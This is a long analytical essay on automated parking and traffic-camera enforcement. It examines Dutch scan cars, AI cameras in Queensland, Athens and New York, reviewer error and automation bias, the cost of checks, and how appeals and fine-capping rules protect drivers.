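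According to Robohub, Shay and her co-authors similarly recommended that a body set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because small details can change the results so much that someone with rule-making authority should decide them. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, observed that tax software already contains many such decisions and that the US tax authority accepts them mostly without question.

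Publishing the code achieves little if only programmers can read it. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for turning statutes into code. Its designers asked students whether they could link the code to the law behind it, and whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law said and nothing more. The designers believe that lawyers who knew the statute well and had some basic training could become confident enough to do so. A city can realistically expect this of its legal department.

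The public decision also has to cover what the cameras do. WhichCar reports that the legal instrument behind Canberra's cameras left out the word "seatbelt". An official insisted that the evidence was correct and that the only doubt was whether a court could admit it. The omission was odd for a scheme that fines people over technicalities, though it may have made no practical difference, since all 20 drivers who had contested their seatbelt fines in court had lost.

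Deciding in advance works very well for translation. Every row in the table of tickets rests on facts that the car recorded, so a council can pick a row and the computer can apply it. Deciding in advance works for an exception only if somebody can turn the exception into a record. Holders of a disabled person's card could phone to register the number plate of the car they are using that day. A council could also replace "except while loading" with twenty free minutes for any registered van, although van drivers having lunch would also park free. A driver with an emergency that nobody listed will still have to appeal.

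An easier way to make a rule mechanical is to abolish the excuse. Western Australia could make drivers liable for a passenger's belt regardless of what they knew. Lawyers call this strict liability, and speeding offences commonly work that way already. The police would no longer have to prove what the driver knew, and the mother driving home from holiday would still owe A$550 for an arm she may not have been able to see. The rule would be easier to automate but worse for the people the excuse had protected. Whitby expressed some sympathy for drivers who have to watch the road and not their passengers, so the harsher rule would likely be controversial.

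A trial period can show which choices are missing, but only if people object during it. Western Australia had eight months of cautions to notice the problem with passengers, but drivers who receive a caution have little reason to write in, and objections increased once drivers faced fines. Baseball players, by contrast, complained about the curveballs as soon as the machine called them strikes. A city running a trial should phone some of the drivers it cautions and ask what happened.

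### What a better model can tell from a picture

Better AI mostly helps with inference. From a sharp image or a few seconds of video, a current model can tell a wallet from a phone in many cases where an older system would have confused them, and it can trace a dark strap across a dark jacket. More frames also help, since an object that the driver lifts to their ear is probably a phone.

A language model can also make translation easier. Given the speed limit statute and a sample of the data, it could list in minutes the points on which the 52 students differed and write test cases for each. But it cannot work out whether the tolerance should be two miles an hour or ten, because the statute does not set one. The model has no more authority to choose a tolerance than a West Point student does.

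When the evidence doesn't show who is exempt, even a better model can't avoid some errors. Suppose 1,000 photographs show a seat belt under someone's arm, 30 of those people have a medical exemption, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. Fining everyone penalises 30 people wrongly, while fining nobody lets 970 offenders off. In general, if a share q of indistinguishable cases is lawful, any system that has only the picture must be wrong in at least the smaller of q and 1 − q of them. A register of exemptions or a letter from the driver adds evidence that can reduce the errors.

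A model that guessed who is exempt based on a passenger's apparent age or frailty would repeat the mistake of fining every car on a road where most people speed, because it would judge people by the group they seem to belong to. Boxes beside an open van are better evidence because they relate to that van and that stop. A second pass by the scan car ten minutes later would provide more evidence and needs no new technology.

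### A test for a rote rule

A city can test whether a rule is mechanical before it issues any fines. It gives only the published rule to two teams of programmers who work independently. Each team writes a program and runs it on the same month of records. Wherever the two lists of fines differ, the programmers have probably found a choice that nobody with authority has made. The council then makes that choice and publishes it, and the teams repeat the test until their lists match.

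Even if the two teams' lists match, both may have left out the same excuse. So the city also audits a random sample of the cases that the programs would fine, including the drivers' own accounts. It counts the cases in which a fact missing from the records would have made the parking or driving lawful. If it finds none in 300 cases, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent. Some drivers will invent excuses, so the count may be a little high, but overcounting is safer than undercounting.

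A rule that passes both checks is rote for that sensor and those records. It may fail with others, so the city should repeat the checks when it changes the sensor or the records. If software has to infer the breach from an image, the city also needs several people to examine the same images separately, without knowing what the software decided. If careful people cannot agree that the object in an image is a phone, the city should not treat the software's answer as a recorded fact.

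An ordinary speed limit with a published tolerance ought to be mechanical enough to enforce without a reviewer. A ban on holding a phone may be too, but the evidence of a violation may still need review. Passenger seat belt rules will need a reviewer for as long as the driver's liability depends on what the driver knew. Paid parking could vary by street. On a residential street where every permit is tied to a number plate, the records may contain everything that matters, and a scan car could then issue fines by itself. On a shopping street full of delivery vans they will not, so the same car would need a warden behind it.

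## Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The April 2026 scan-car study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers a system in which a person judges every flagged car. It is useful evidence about reviewers, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they catch.

### Nine municipalities and their fines

The authority sent questions to ten municipalities in late 2024, and the nine that used scan cars supplied data. It also interviewed suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group, and read council papers and tender documents. It kept the municipalities anonymous because it was not investigating whether any of them had broken the law.

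One supplier told the authority that a scan car can check 1,200 parked cars an hour. If the national register of permits and payments shows a right to park, the system deletes the pictures. Otherwise it sends them to a person for review.

The municipalities in the study issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024. The authority scaled that figure up by population and estimated that the 40 largest Dutch municipalities issue 3 to 5 million fines a year from 250 to 375 million scans, or about one fine for every 75 scans. National rules cap the charge at €78.80, and the authority estimates that the fines total €250 to €375 million a year.

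These national figures are rough, and the authority allows for a margin of about 20 per cent. Population is a poor guide to how many fines a municipality issues. Two of the country's biggest cities issued 55 and 80 fines per 100 residents, while five mid-sized municipalities issued between 5 and about 40.

The authority's estimate that more than 10 per cent of the fines are wrong is also indirect, because nobody re-examined a random sample. Municipalities had cancelled about 10 per cent of fines after drivers objected, and the authority reasoned that other drivers must have paid wrong fines without objecting. This reasoning is sensible, but a few municipalities also counted fines they had cancelled for reasons other than error. The true share is probably above 10 per cent, but the data do not prove it.

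### Two in a thousand or two in eleven

The table sets out all 1,000 cars in the authority's example, in which two of the 11 fines are wrong.

| | Fined | Not fined | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No right to park | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Right to park | 2 | 989 | 991 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

The row of drivers with a right to park shows that 2 of 991 were fined, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. The column of fined drivers shows that 2 of 11 had a right to park, a false discovery rate of 18 per cent. For a driver who has been fined, the false discovery rate is the relevant one.

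The authority may have calculated its own 15 per cent figure by dividing two wrong fines per 1,000 scans by the national rate of 13.3 fines per 1,000 scans (one per 75).

The false discovery rate also depends on how many drivers pay. Suppose half the offenders in the example start buying tickets because of the scan cars. The city would then issue 4.5 correct fines and two wrong ones per 1,000 scans. The share of fines that were wrong would rise from 18 to 31 per cent, even though the software and the reviewers were no less accurate than before.

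This matters for the claim in the study's conclusion that scan cars have sharply raised the share of fines that are wrong. Earlier in the study, the authority writes that its data are too incomplete to compare enforcement with and without scan cars. The earlier statement is more credible. The number of wrong fines has very likely risen, because scan cars check so many more vehicles, but nobody knows what share of fines was wrong when wardens checked vehicles on foot.

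### Three ways to review a flag

According to the study's main text, four of the nine municipalities review flagged cars only from an office. Three also review from an office but send a warden to the car if the office worker is unsure. Two always send a warden, who looks up the plate again and decides on the spot. However, an annex lists five municipalities that review only remotely and four that send a warden when the pictures are unclear, so it is uncertain how many visit every flagged car.

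The office workers sit in a closed room and look at several pictures of each car, along with the plate number the software read. Often the screen also shows earlier fines and the colour and model on record for that plate. The workers then decide whether to issue a fine. Their employers set no time limit, but the authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that the workers judge tens of images a minute, which would mean three seconds per image at a rate of 20 a minute.

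A reviewer can notice in three seconds that the plate in the picture differs from the one on the screen. Finding a disabled person's card behind a reflecting windscreen is harder, and the picture cannot show that the driver is upstairs delivering a washing machine. The authority recommends sending wardens more often, but the study does not compare error rates between the three forms of review, so it cannot show how many wrong fines a warden's visit prevents.

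The headline of DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) is slightly misleading, because people made the final decisions. In June, interior minister Heerma answered parliament's question about compulsory human checks in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (2026), and concluded from the study that such checks do not rule out mistakes.

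Reviewers miss some wrong fines, but no safeguard catches every error. A city deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to know what share of wrong fines they catch, and it cannot work that out from only the number they missed.

### The errors that never became fines

The share of issued fines that are wrong doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose 100 fines go out, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct flag. The machine may have made only those 10 errors, with reviewers catching none, or it may have made 100, with reviewers catching 90.

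| Share of errors caught | Flags behind every 100 fines | Wrong flags among them | Share wrong before review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 110 | 20 | 18% |
| 90% | 190 | 100 | 53% |

If a city dismissed its reviewers, nothing would change in the first row, but more than half its fines would be wrong in the last. The Dutch study gives no error rate from before the review, so it is compatible with every row.

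Municipalities or their suppliers may already hold some of the missing numbers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduces an example of what a municipality can require its parking contractor to report, including how many flagged cars were followed up without a fine. A municipality that also recorded the reason for each rejection could separate misread plates from other cases, such as drivers who were unloading.

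### Where reviewers reject most flags

Queensland does publish such numbers for its phone and seat-belt cameras. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the cameras' AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024. It sent 2.7 million of them to the contractor's staff, who forwarded 137,000 to the state revenue office. Two people there reviewed each one, and the office issued 114,000 fines.

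The contractor's staff rejected about 95 per cent of the AI's flags. If the state had issued a fine for every flag, it would have sent out more than twenty times as many fines. This is the strongest evidence here that human review can do a lot of good.

A fully automated scheme with the same software would not necessarily be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Queensland uses the AI to discard pictures that are unlikely to show an offence, and it accepts a large number of reviews while the contractor improves the software. If the software issued fines by itself, the state would use a stricter setting that flagged only the clearest cases. More offenders would escape, but a much larger share of the flags would be correct.

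The revenue office declined to issue fines in about a sixth of the 137,000 cases, even though a contractor's reviewer had approved all of them. Some of those cases may have had clear pictures but been rejected for another reason. Still, a city with only one reviewer per case should not assume that one review is enough.

Victoria's cameras for the same offences also have several stages of human review before the police decide. In VAGO's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), the state's auditors found that this process was working as intended, but they were concerned that the responsible department had accepted some of the contractor's performance figures without checking them. Privacy rules limit how long anyone can study the reviewers' decisions, because the department and contractor must delete rejected images within 30 days, or within six months if they need them for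 monitoring.

Results from Athens look even worse, though partly for legal reasons. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* reports leaked data from a pilot in which AI cameras flagged about 13,000 cases in April and May 2026. Police reviewed 5,500 and accepted 400. However, 3,800 of the rejected cases concerned average speeds, which Greek law does not yet allow police to use as evidence. The software may have measured those speeds correctly.

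That leaves about 1,700 cases that the officers judged on their merits, and they rejected 1,300 of them, or 76 per cent. The software had mistaken dark objects for phones and gear changes for phone use. It missed belts against dark shirts, and it flagged passengers in some empty front seats, a mistake that anyone looking at the picture could have corrected.

The Greek government's figures are hard to reconcile with the leak. The government counted 2,453 confirmed fines between late March and late May, many more than 400. Drivers objected to 420 of these, and the state accepted 52 objections, mostly because of medical emergencies, which a reviewer could hardly have seen in the picture. Police sources were vaguer but broadly agreed with the leak, telling Ta Nea that flags quite often fail when traffic police recheck the video.

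The reviewers in Queensland and Athens had an easier job than the Dutch ones in one important respect. Their software inferred the offence from an image, and a reviewer could look at the same image and disagree. A Dutch reviewer usually sees a parked car that, according to the register, has no right to be there. When there is a mistake, it is often in the register or in something outside the frame.

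### New York's bus cameras

New York's transport authority mounts AI cameras on buses to catch cars that block bus lanes, and it also has a person review each citation. In 2024, the reviewers let through about 3,800 mistaken tickets, nearly 900 of them for legally parked cars, according to NBC New York reporting cited in *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets* (Alaniz, 2024).

The transport authority blamed the way it had programmed the cameras for particular routes. On one route they misidentified legally parked cars, and on another they issued tickets before full enforcement had begun. A reviewer looking at a picture of a car in a bus lane cannot tell that full enforcement there has not begun. The reviewers have less of an excuse for missing the errors with parked cars, since many of the drivers received photographs showing that they had parked legally.

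Once the transport authority found the fault, it corrected the software, cancelled the tickets and refunded the drivers who had paid. A reviewer might have prevented a dozen wrong tickets by rejecting the first dozen pictures, and thousands by also asking why the pictures all came from the same route, but only if asking that had been part of the job.

### Why people agree with the machine

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks automation bias may make the Dutch errors worse. Reviewers come to expect the technology to be right, so they check less carefully and may not notice that a picture shows too little to support a decision. The authority did not test this on the reviewers, but psychologists and other researchers have run experiments on people in similar positions.

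Even trained reviewers can miss a system's mistakes when the decision matters far more than a parking fine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

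Some experiments have found no extra deference to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When a prediction conflicted with other evidence, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. That is reassuring about civil servants' attitude to computers, but a reviewer who readily defers to both still adds little.

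Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who worked without one.

None of these people was checking parking pictures at 20 a minute, so their percentages do not apply to parking reviewers. If anything, parking reviewers seem to be in a worse position. If nine flags in ten are correct, a reviewer who always clicks yes will usually be right and will finish early. In Queensland, the contractor's staff reject 19 flags in 20, so any habit a reviewer forms there will probably be to say no. That lets some offenders off but does not fine innocent people.

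### The price of three seconds

Reviewers in the Dutch case appear to be very cheap, so bias is a weaker reason to remove them than it would be if they were expensive. At an assumed wage of €30 an hour and 20 images a minute, a reviewer checks 1,200 images an hour, at 2.5 cents each. The hypothetical reviewer in the earlier examples cost 50 cents a case, twenty times as much.

The break-even test, which compares the cost of review with the harm it prevents, then gives a striking result. Take 10 per cent as the share of flags that are wrong and €78.80 as the harm of a wrong fine, and assume that the reviewer never rejects a correct flag. The share of errors the reviewer has to catch is

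0.025 ÷ (0.10 × 78.80) = 0.3 per cent

Stopping one wrong fine covers the cost of reviewing more than 3,000 pictures. The table also includes a slower check at the same wage and a warden's visit. The €6 cost of the visit is also an assumption.

| Form of review | Cost per case | Share of errors it must catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three seconds at a screen | €0.025 | 0.3% |
| One minute at a screen | €0.50 | 6% |
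| Visit by a warden | €6.00 | 76% |

The table probably slightly understates the value of review. The 10 per cent error rate comes from fines that had already passed a reviewer. If reviewers caught some errors and rejected few correct flags, the rate was higher before review, and each check was worth more. The €78.80 also leaves out the time a driver spends on an objection, though it overstates the loss for a driver who gets a quick refund.

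Other simplifications work the opposite way, though the share of errors that reviewers must catch remains very low. A case comes with several pictures, so 20 images a minute may mean only five cases. The check would then cost ten cents and have to catch 1.3 per cent of the errors. Reviewers also let offenders go. If they wrongly rejected one correct flag in a hundred, and each lost fine was worth €20 to the city in better parking behaviour, the three-second check would have to catch 2.6 per cent.

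Across the Netherlands, three-second checks on 4 million flags would cost about €100,000 in wages. If all 4 million led to fines and a tenth were wrong, the wrong fines would cost drivers €31.5 million before refunds. Desks and supervisors would add to the €100,000, but that estimate would have to be far too low to change the conclusion. Municipalities would save almost nothing by dismissing reviewers who work this fast, so wage savings alone cannot justify full automation.

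The case for removing the reviewer could rest on Green's worry that reviewers create a false sense of security. But a council could instead keep the reviewer and stop presenting the check as a safeguard, which would still protect drivers whose misread plates the reviewer catches.

Warden visits are harder to justify. Wardens would have to catch about three in four errors for visits to every case to be worth the cost, and a van may have driven off before they arrive. Sending them only to doubtful cases makes more sense. If 40 per cent of those cases were wrong, wardens would need to catch only 19 per cent of the errors to justify a €6 visit. This supports the municipalities that send somebody when the office worker is unsure, provided that office workers can recognise doubtful cases in the three seconds they spend on a picture.

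### Checks that need no reviewer

Some errors are easier for software to catch than for a person. Software could compare the colour and make on record with the picture, instead of showing them to reviewers, and hold back any flag where the two disagree. This would catch a red van matched to the record of a grey hatchback, but not a grey Volkswagen Golf whose dented plate was misread as another grey Golf's.

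How much this check can achieve depends on how often cameras misread plates. Which? cites an estimate by Fraser Sampson, the former surveillance camera commissioner, that plate-reading cameras in Britain are about 97 per cent accurate. If Dutch scan cars were equally accurate, they would misread about 30 plates in every 1,000 scans. Most of those cars would appear not to have paid, since drivers pay under their real number. Yet 1,000 scans lead to only 11 fines. Either the Dutch cameras are much more accurate, or software and reviewers are removing many of the misreadings.

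Some Dutch parking companies run an overnight check to catch payments that reach the register late. It costs very little and delays the fine by a few hours. A reviewer cannot catch these payments, because the screen still shows during review that nobody has paid.

Breda has a simpler safeguard for people who have just parked. According to Breda Council's *Parking checks by scan cars*, drivers have ten minutes to pay after a scan car photographs their vehicle. Without that rule, a driver could get a fine while still walking to the ticket machine.

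The table compares these checks with human review. Its entries are judgements about what each check can see, not measured results.

| Cause of the wrong fine | Quick look at the pictures | Colour and make check | Overnight payment check | Warden at the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread plate | Often catches it | Often catches it | No | Yes |
| Payment recorded late | No | No | Yes | Only if the register has caught up |
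| Disabled person's card on the dashboard | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Driver unloading | Sometimes | No | No | Usually, if still there |

The software checks cover the top half of the table well but none of the bottom half. Better records help with disabled parking cards. Since 2024, Dutch cardholders have been able to use an app called Parken Plus to link their card to up to three number plates. This helps only people who can manage the app and its government login, or who have someone to help them.

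A current vision model could search every picture for a card or an open boot without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. Municipalities should try this as an extra way to hold back fines, but they shouldn't take it as proof that the remaining fines are right.

### Planting mistakes in the queue

A municipality can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can mix 200 flags that it knows to be wrong into an ordinary week's work, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and count how many they reject. If they reject 100, the true share of wrong flags they catch is probably between 43 and 57 per cent. Adding flags that it knows to be right would show how often reviewers let offenders off. The system must block the planted cases after review so that no driver receives a fine for one.

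The planted cases need to resemble the errors that drivers actually suffer, because a test made up of obviously misread plates would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. The municipality should take its cases from successful objections and from an audit, include each kind of error in roughly the proportion in which it occurs, and use the pictures exactly as the reviewers would have seen them.

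Reviewers who spend three seconds on each picture would be worth their wages even if they caught only 2 per cent of these errors. But 98 of every 100 wrongly flagged drivers would still get a fine, and the municipality could not honestly tell them that the reviewers were a safeguard.

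## Are small penalties small for everyone, and do appeals repair mistakes?

A driver whose wrongful fine gets past the reviewer can still appeal. Defenders of full automation rely on this, reasoning that a mistaken €78.80 fine does little harm if the city refunds it. The Dutch interior minister, Heerma, took much the same position in June 2026, telling parliament that anyone can object, by post if they prefer. Heerma conceded that people sometimes have to point out the government's mistakes themselves. When asked whether the government could rule out people losing money by paying wrongful fines in the meantime or by proving their case, Heerma replied only that the collection rules take account of financial consequences.

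### How one mistake becomes nine fines

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a driver who told the municipality about a new number plate. The municipality did not save the change properly, and the driver soon had nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp. At the usual €78.80 each, the fines alone would have come to €709.20.

Fines pile up like this because scan cars check the same street more often than wardens did, and drivers learn of each fine later. Wardens left tickets under the windscreen wiper, where drivers found them the same day, but scan-car fines arrive by post or in an online government mailbox, often days afterwards. Ombudsman Den Haag (2024), the complaints office for The Hague, investigated a case in which the city fined a man on 6 June 2021 and sent the notice on 13 June.

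If f is the number of fines a day, d the days before the driver reads the first notice and c the days the city then needs to correct the fault, the driver collects roughly

fines = f × (d + c)

A driver whose car is scanned once a day, who waits seven days for the first notice and needs two more to get the register corrected, receives nine fines. A ticket under the wiper would have reduced that to two. Drivers who did break the rules, for example because they misread a parking sign, can get just as many.

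Unpaid fines can then become much more expensive. One big city in the authority's study demands payment within 14 days and may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay every fine plus €158 for removing the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. If the owner misses that deadline, the city tows the car, which costs another €461.

The authority describes an owner who gets five fines in one day, does not act in time, and could owe €1,000 within three weeks. Five fines, the clamp and the tow add up to €1,013, but the city's rule requires more than five fines. A sixth would bring the total to about €1,092. This case is hypothetical, unlike the one with nine fines and the clamp.

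Cancelling a fine does not always remove its cause. The man in The Hague received three wrongful fines between December 2019 and February 2020 because the scan software read an H at the end of a number plate as an R. The city cancelled them after he phoned. He also went to the ombudsman, and after the third fine the city took measures to prevent a repeat, but he received a fourth in June 2021.

### The same fine, different burdens

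Disabled people can be wrongly fined in more ways than other drivers. A remote reviewer may miss the disabled parking card on the dashboard, and the rules for cardholders differ between municipalities. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that a card can expire while its holder waits for the medical examination needed to renew it.

The Minister van Langdurige Zorg, Jeugd en Sport (2026), who is responsible for disability policy, points to Parkerenplus, the shared system behind the app for linking a card to number plates. Cardholders who register once can use the paid parking areas of every participating municipality, and a helpline is open 24 hours a day. Most municipalities also keep ordinary disabled bays where the card on the dashboard is enough. But only about thirty municipalities have joined, while at least forty use scan cars, so around ten or more must be scanning without it. The minister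 maintains that the differences in local rules do not limit cardholders' mobility, but they do give cardholders more to check before each trip, and those who get it wrong face a fine.

People who struggle with digital services may not learn of a fine until it has increased. Jacobs, in *Calls mount for all parking fines in the Netherlands to be sent*, reports figures that the Dutch broadcaster NOS collected on fines sent through MijnOverheid, the government's online mailbox.

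| Place | Missed the payment deadline after a digital notice | Missed it after a paper notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 36% | 20% |
| Almelo, Enschede, Hengelo and Oldenzaal | 28% | 13% |

People choose whether to receive government post digitally, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The figures therefore do not prove that digital delivery causes missed deadlines, though it's easy to see how it could. In AutoWeek's *Scanauto’s leggen massaal onterechte boetes op*, a spokesperson for the data protection authority says that older people who once agreed to digital post often do not realise that this includes parking fines, and that forgetting a password is enough to make someone miss one. Younger people miss messages too. Nationale ombudsman's *Hoezo MijnOverheid*, an older report on digital government post, describes Koen, 35, who had activated his mailbox years before and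 hardly ever looked at it. He found out about a fine for a late vehicle inspection when he received a reminder to pay.

The first reminder of a missed digital parking fine also goes to the online mailbox, and only the next one comes on paper, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP*. The National Ombudsman wants municipalities to post every parking fine. If a letter costs €1 and the delivery method explains the whole difference in missed deadlines in Amsterdam, 100 letters would prevent 16 missed deadlines at €6.25 each. If the true effect is half as large, the price rises to €12.50, which still seems reasonable.

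Some people read the notice in time and still cannot pay. If a driver has €1,000 left after the month's bills, a fine of €78.80 takes about 8 per cent of it, but a driver with €60 left has to borrow or leave another bill unpaid. If that driver pays late, surcharges make the same overstay cost more for the person least able to afford it. In the early 2010s, the Dutch state did not allow instalments for traffic fines, and people who were willing to pay but could not pay the whole sum at once faced large surcharges and even detention. In April 2026, parliament held a round table on traffic fines and growing payment problems, which covered both the original amounts and the increases for late payment (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

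The Fines and Fees Justice Center warns that unpaid camera fines in the United States can also lead to the suspension of a driver's licence. Drivers with savings can avoid this by paying at once and arguing later, but those without savings may lose their licence and then the job they needed to pay the fine. Suspension therefore makes a small fine a serious penalty mainly for people who are short of money.

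Income-based fines would make the burden more equal. Finland uses them for serious speeding, and Washington State halves some camera fines for people on public assistance who ask. A city that wants to keep a flat fine could offer everyone instalments and stop adding surcharges while they are paying. Neither change requires an official to judge the driver's circumstances, so both are compatible with full automation.

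### What the appeal figures reveal

Press accounts of the Dutch study, such as those in Blik op Nieuws and IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines*, report that 40 to 62 per cent of objections succeed. That range comes from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement and does not appear in the study. The study estimates that people file 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and that municipalities uphold 300,000 to 450,000 of them, or 60 per cent. In its worked example, one of two objections succeeds, which is also within the announced range.

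Individual cities vary more widely. According to NOS figures in the Dutch magazine LINDA., Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75 per cent of objections, Amsterdam 66 per cent and The Hague 37 per cent. Cities also differ in how forgiving they are, so these figures don't show that Utrecht makes twice as many mistakes as The Hague. Amsterdam, for example, often cancels a correct fine if the driver paid but typed the wrong number plate, or did not know that a street was divided between two parking zones.

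Amsterdam's own data for 2025 separate this leniency from errors. The German transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende published the data in *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026). The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 fines.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 fines |
| --- | --- |
| Driver did not object | 823 |
| City rejected the objection | 62 |
| City forgave the driver's own mistake | 92 |
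| City cancelled the fine because of a scanning or database error | 18 |
| City cancelled the fine for another reason | 3 |
| Other outcome | 2 |

Amsterdam upheld 113 objections per 1,000 fines, but attributed only 18 of them to scanning or database errors. This weakens the data protection authority's estimate that more than 10 per cent of Dutch scan-car fines are wrong, because the authority counted upheld objections as wrongful fines. If other cities are as lenient as Amsterdam, much of that 10 per cent consists of correct fines that officials chose to cancel. However, the city classified the cases itself, and one official might record a disputed unloading stop as an error and another as leniency.

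The 823 drivers who did not object are a bigger source of uncertainty. If h is the share of drivers affected by a scanning or database error who object, and all of them win, there are 18 ÷ h such errors per 1,000 fines.

| Share of these drivers who object | Errors per 1,000 fines | Errors nobody challenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 36 | 18 |
| 25% | 72 | 54 |
| 10% | 180 | 162 |

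Every row is consistent with the same number of objections and the same success rate, so Amsterdam could have very few errors or a great many. Only a random audit that includes people who never objected would show which.

The drivers who do not object may also be those with the most errors to correct. Somebody who has trouble registering a number plate in a parking app will probably also have trouble with an online objection form. Others decide that objecting to a €78.80 fine is not worth an evening's work, or pay quickly because they fear the surcharge. Huq's expectation that wealth and knowledge predict who appeals seems well founded here, so appeals may work worst for the groups most affected by scan-car errors.

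The success rate of objections is, by itself, weak evidence of how reliable an enforcement system is. According to the Greek government, drivers in the Athens camera pilot objected to 17 per cent of fines, almost exactly the same share as in Amsterdam. The Greek state had accepted only 12 per cent of those objections, compared with 64 per cent in Amsterdam, though some of the Greek objections may still have been undecided. This difference does not show that the Athens cameras were five times as reliable as Amsterdam's scan cars.

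A low appeal rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. Directoraat-Generaal Rechtspleging en Rechtshandhaving (2026), part of the Dutch justice ministry, notes that the state imposed nearly 8.5 million traffic penalties in 2023, most of them through automatic systems, and collected 93 per cent, while relatively few people appealed. The ministry takes this to mean that enforcement is efficient and that legal protection remains intact. But a driver who pays a wrongful fine to avoid trouble raises the collection rate and lowers the appeal rate. Even at a collection rate of 93 per cent, almost 600,000 penalties went uncollected.

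### What makes an appeal useful

A driver needs to see the evidence before deciding whether to object. In January 2025, only one of the nine municipalities that answered Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told drivers in the notice that they could see the photographs if they objected. In two others, this did not apply because a warden issued the fine at the car. None of the nine mentioned in the notice that it used a scan car. If the software misreads a dented plate as another driver's, that driver may receive a fine from a town where their car has never been, with no hint of what went wrong. A photograph on the notice would settle such a case quickly and save other drivers from making hopeless objections.

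Two of the nine municipalities suspended payment while they considered an objection, and a few more began to do so during 2025. Without suspension, a wrongly fined driver has to pay and can get the money back only after the city decides. That may be tolerable for one fine, but the driver with nine would have had to pay €709.20 up front.

Even if suspending payment during an objection encourages drivers to object merely to put off paying, the delay would cost the city little. At 6 per cent interest, waiting three months for €78.80 costs €1.18, which the city could add to the bill of any driver whose objection fails. Extra objections would also take staff time, but a photograph on the notice should discourage many of them.

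The time allowed for payment also matters. Among the municipalities that gave a figure, it ranged from 14 to 30 days, compared with eight weeks for a Dutch traffic fine. The two big cities used scan cars most and allowed the least time, 14 and 17 days. The legal minimum of 14 days comes from a 1990 tax collection law. The government had first proposed ten days. Some members of parliament thought this very short, even though they expected such tax demands to go mainly to businesses, and one said people would need time to write a reasoned objection. The debate did not consider drivers who build up several fines before reading their mail.

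Amsterdam's figures also show why the person who hears the objection needs the power to forgive. In 92 of every 1,000 cases, the scan car correctly identified a driver with no valid right to park, and an official cancelled the fine anyway. A program that only rechecked the payment register would have upheld all 92 fines. This is good evidence for the middle view, because it shows that a city can forgive on a large scale after issuing fines. The city could also avoid issuing some of these fines, since software can detect when somebody paid for a plate one character away from the one in the picture.

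But only people who ask receive such mercy. Green complains that appeals put the work on people the system has already harmed. This complaint is especially strong when fines accumulate, because the driver has to object to each one. A city can remove most of that work by treating an objection to one fine as an objection to the whole series. When an official finds that a register entry is wrong, the city should cancel every fine that resulted from it, including those the driver never mentioned.

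### How far circuit breakers let a debt grow

A circuit breaker can limit the damage before the driver knows about the fines. The table uses the rules that the nine municipalities reported to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in January 2025. It assumes €78.80 per fine and leaves out the unpaid parking charge and any surcharges.

| Municipality | Rule | Largest debt in two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
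| Big city, 17 days to pay | Three fines in two weeks, then an investigation | €236.40 |
| Big city, 14 days to pay | One a day in the same place, five a day in total; alerts for permit holders with several fines | €1,103.20 if the car stays put, €5,516 if it moves |
| Mid-sized | One a day | €1,103.20 |
| Mid-sized | One, then three days without fines, then one a day while staff contact the owner | €866.80 if the car stays put and the contact fails |
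| Mid-sized | An alert at the third fine, after which staff follow set steps | €236.40 if staff stop the fines then, otherwise no limit |
| Mid-sized | Staff use their judgement, with no fixed number | No fixed limit |
| Two mid-sized | No automatic limit | No limit |
| Smaller | No automatic limit; the driver has to contact the municipality | No limit |

The €5,516 total is far-fetched, because the driver would have to collect fines in five different places every day for a fortnight. But fourteen fines are quite possible for a car that stays in one street, including in the municipalities without a limit if a scan car passes every day. One municipality in the study scans its parking areas at least once every 24 hours.

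A limit of one fine a day stops a car from getting three in an afternoon, but fines can still add up during the long wait for the first notice. A limit over two weeks protects the driver during that wait. The second big city's alert for permit holders, triggered by three fines in one week, could help, but the software may not recognise a driver as a permit holder if the permit is mistakenly missing from the register.

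Reviewers are a poor substitute for a circuit breaker. If the city that issued the nine fines worked like those in the study, a person approved each one, perhaps with the earlier fines on the same screen. Each picture showed a car without a registered right to park, so each approval looked correct. The number of fines was the suspicious part, and a computer can count them.

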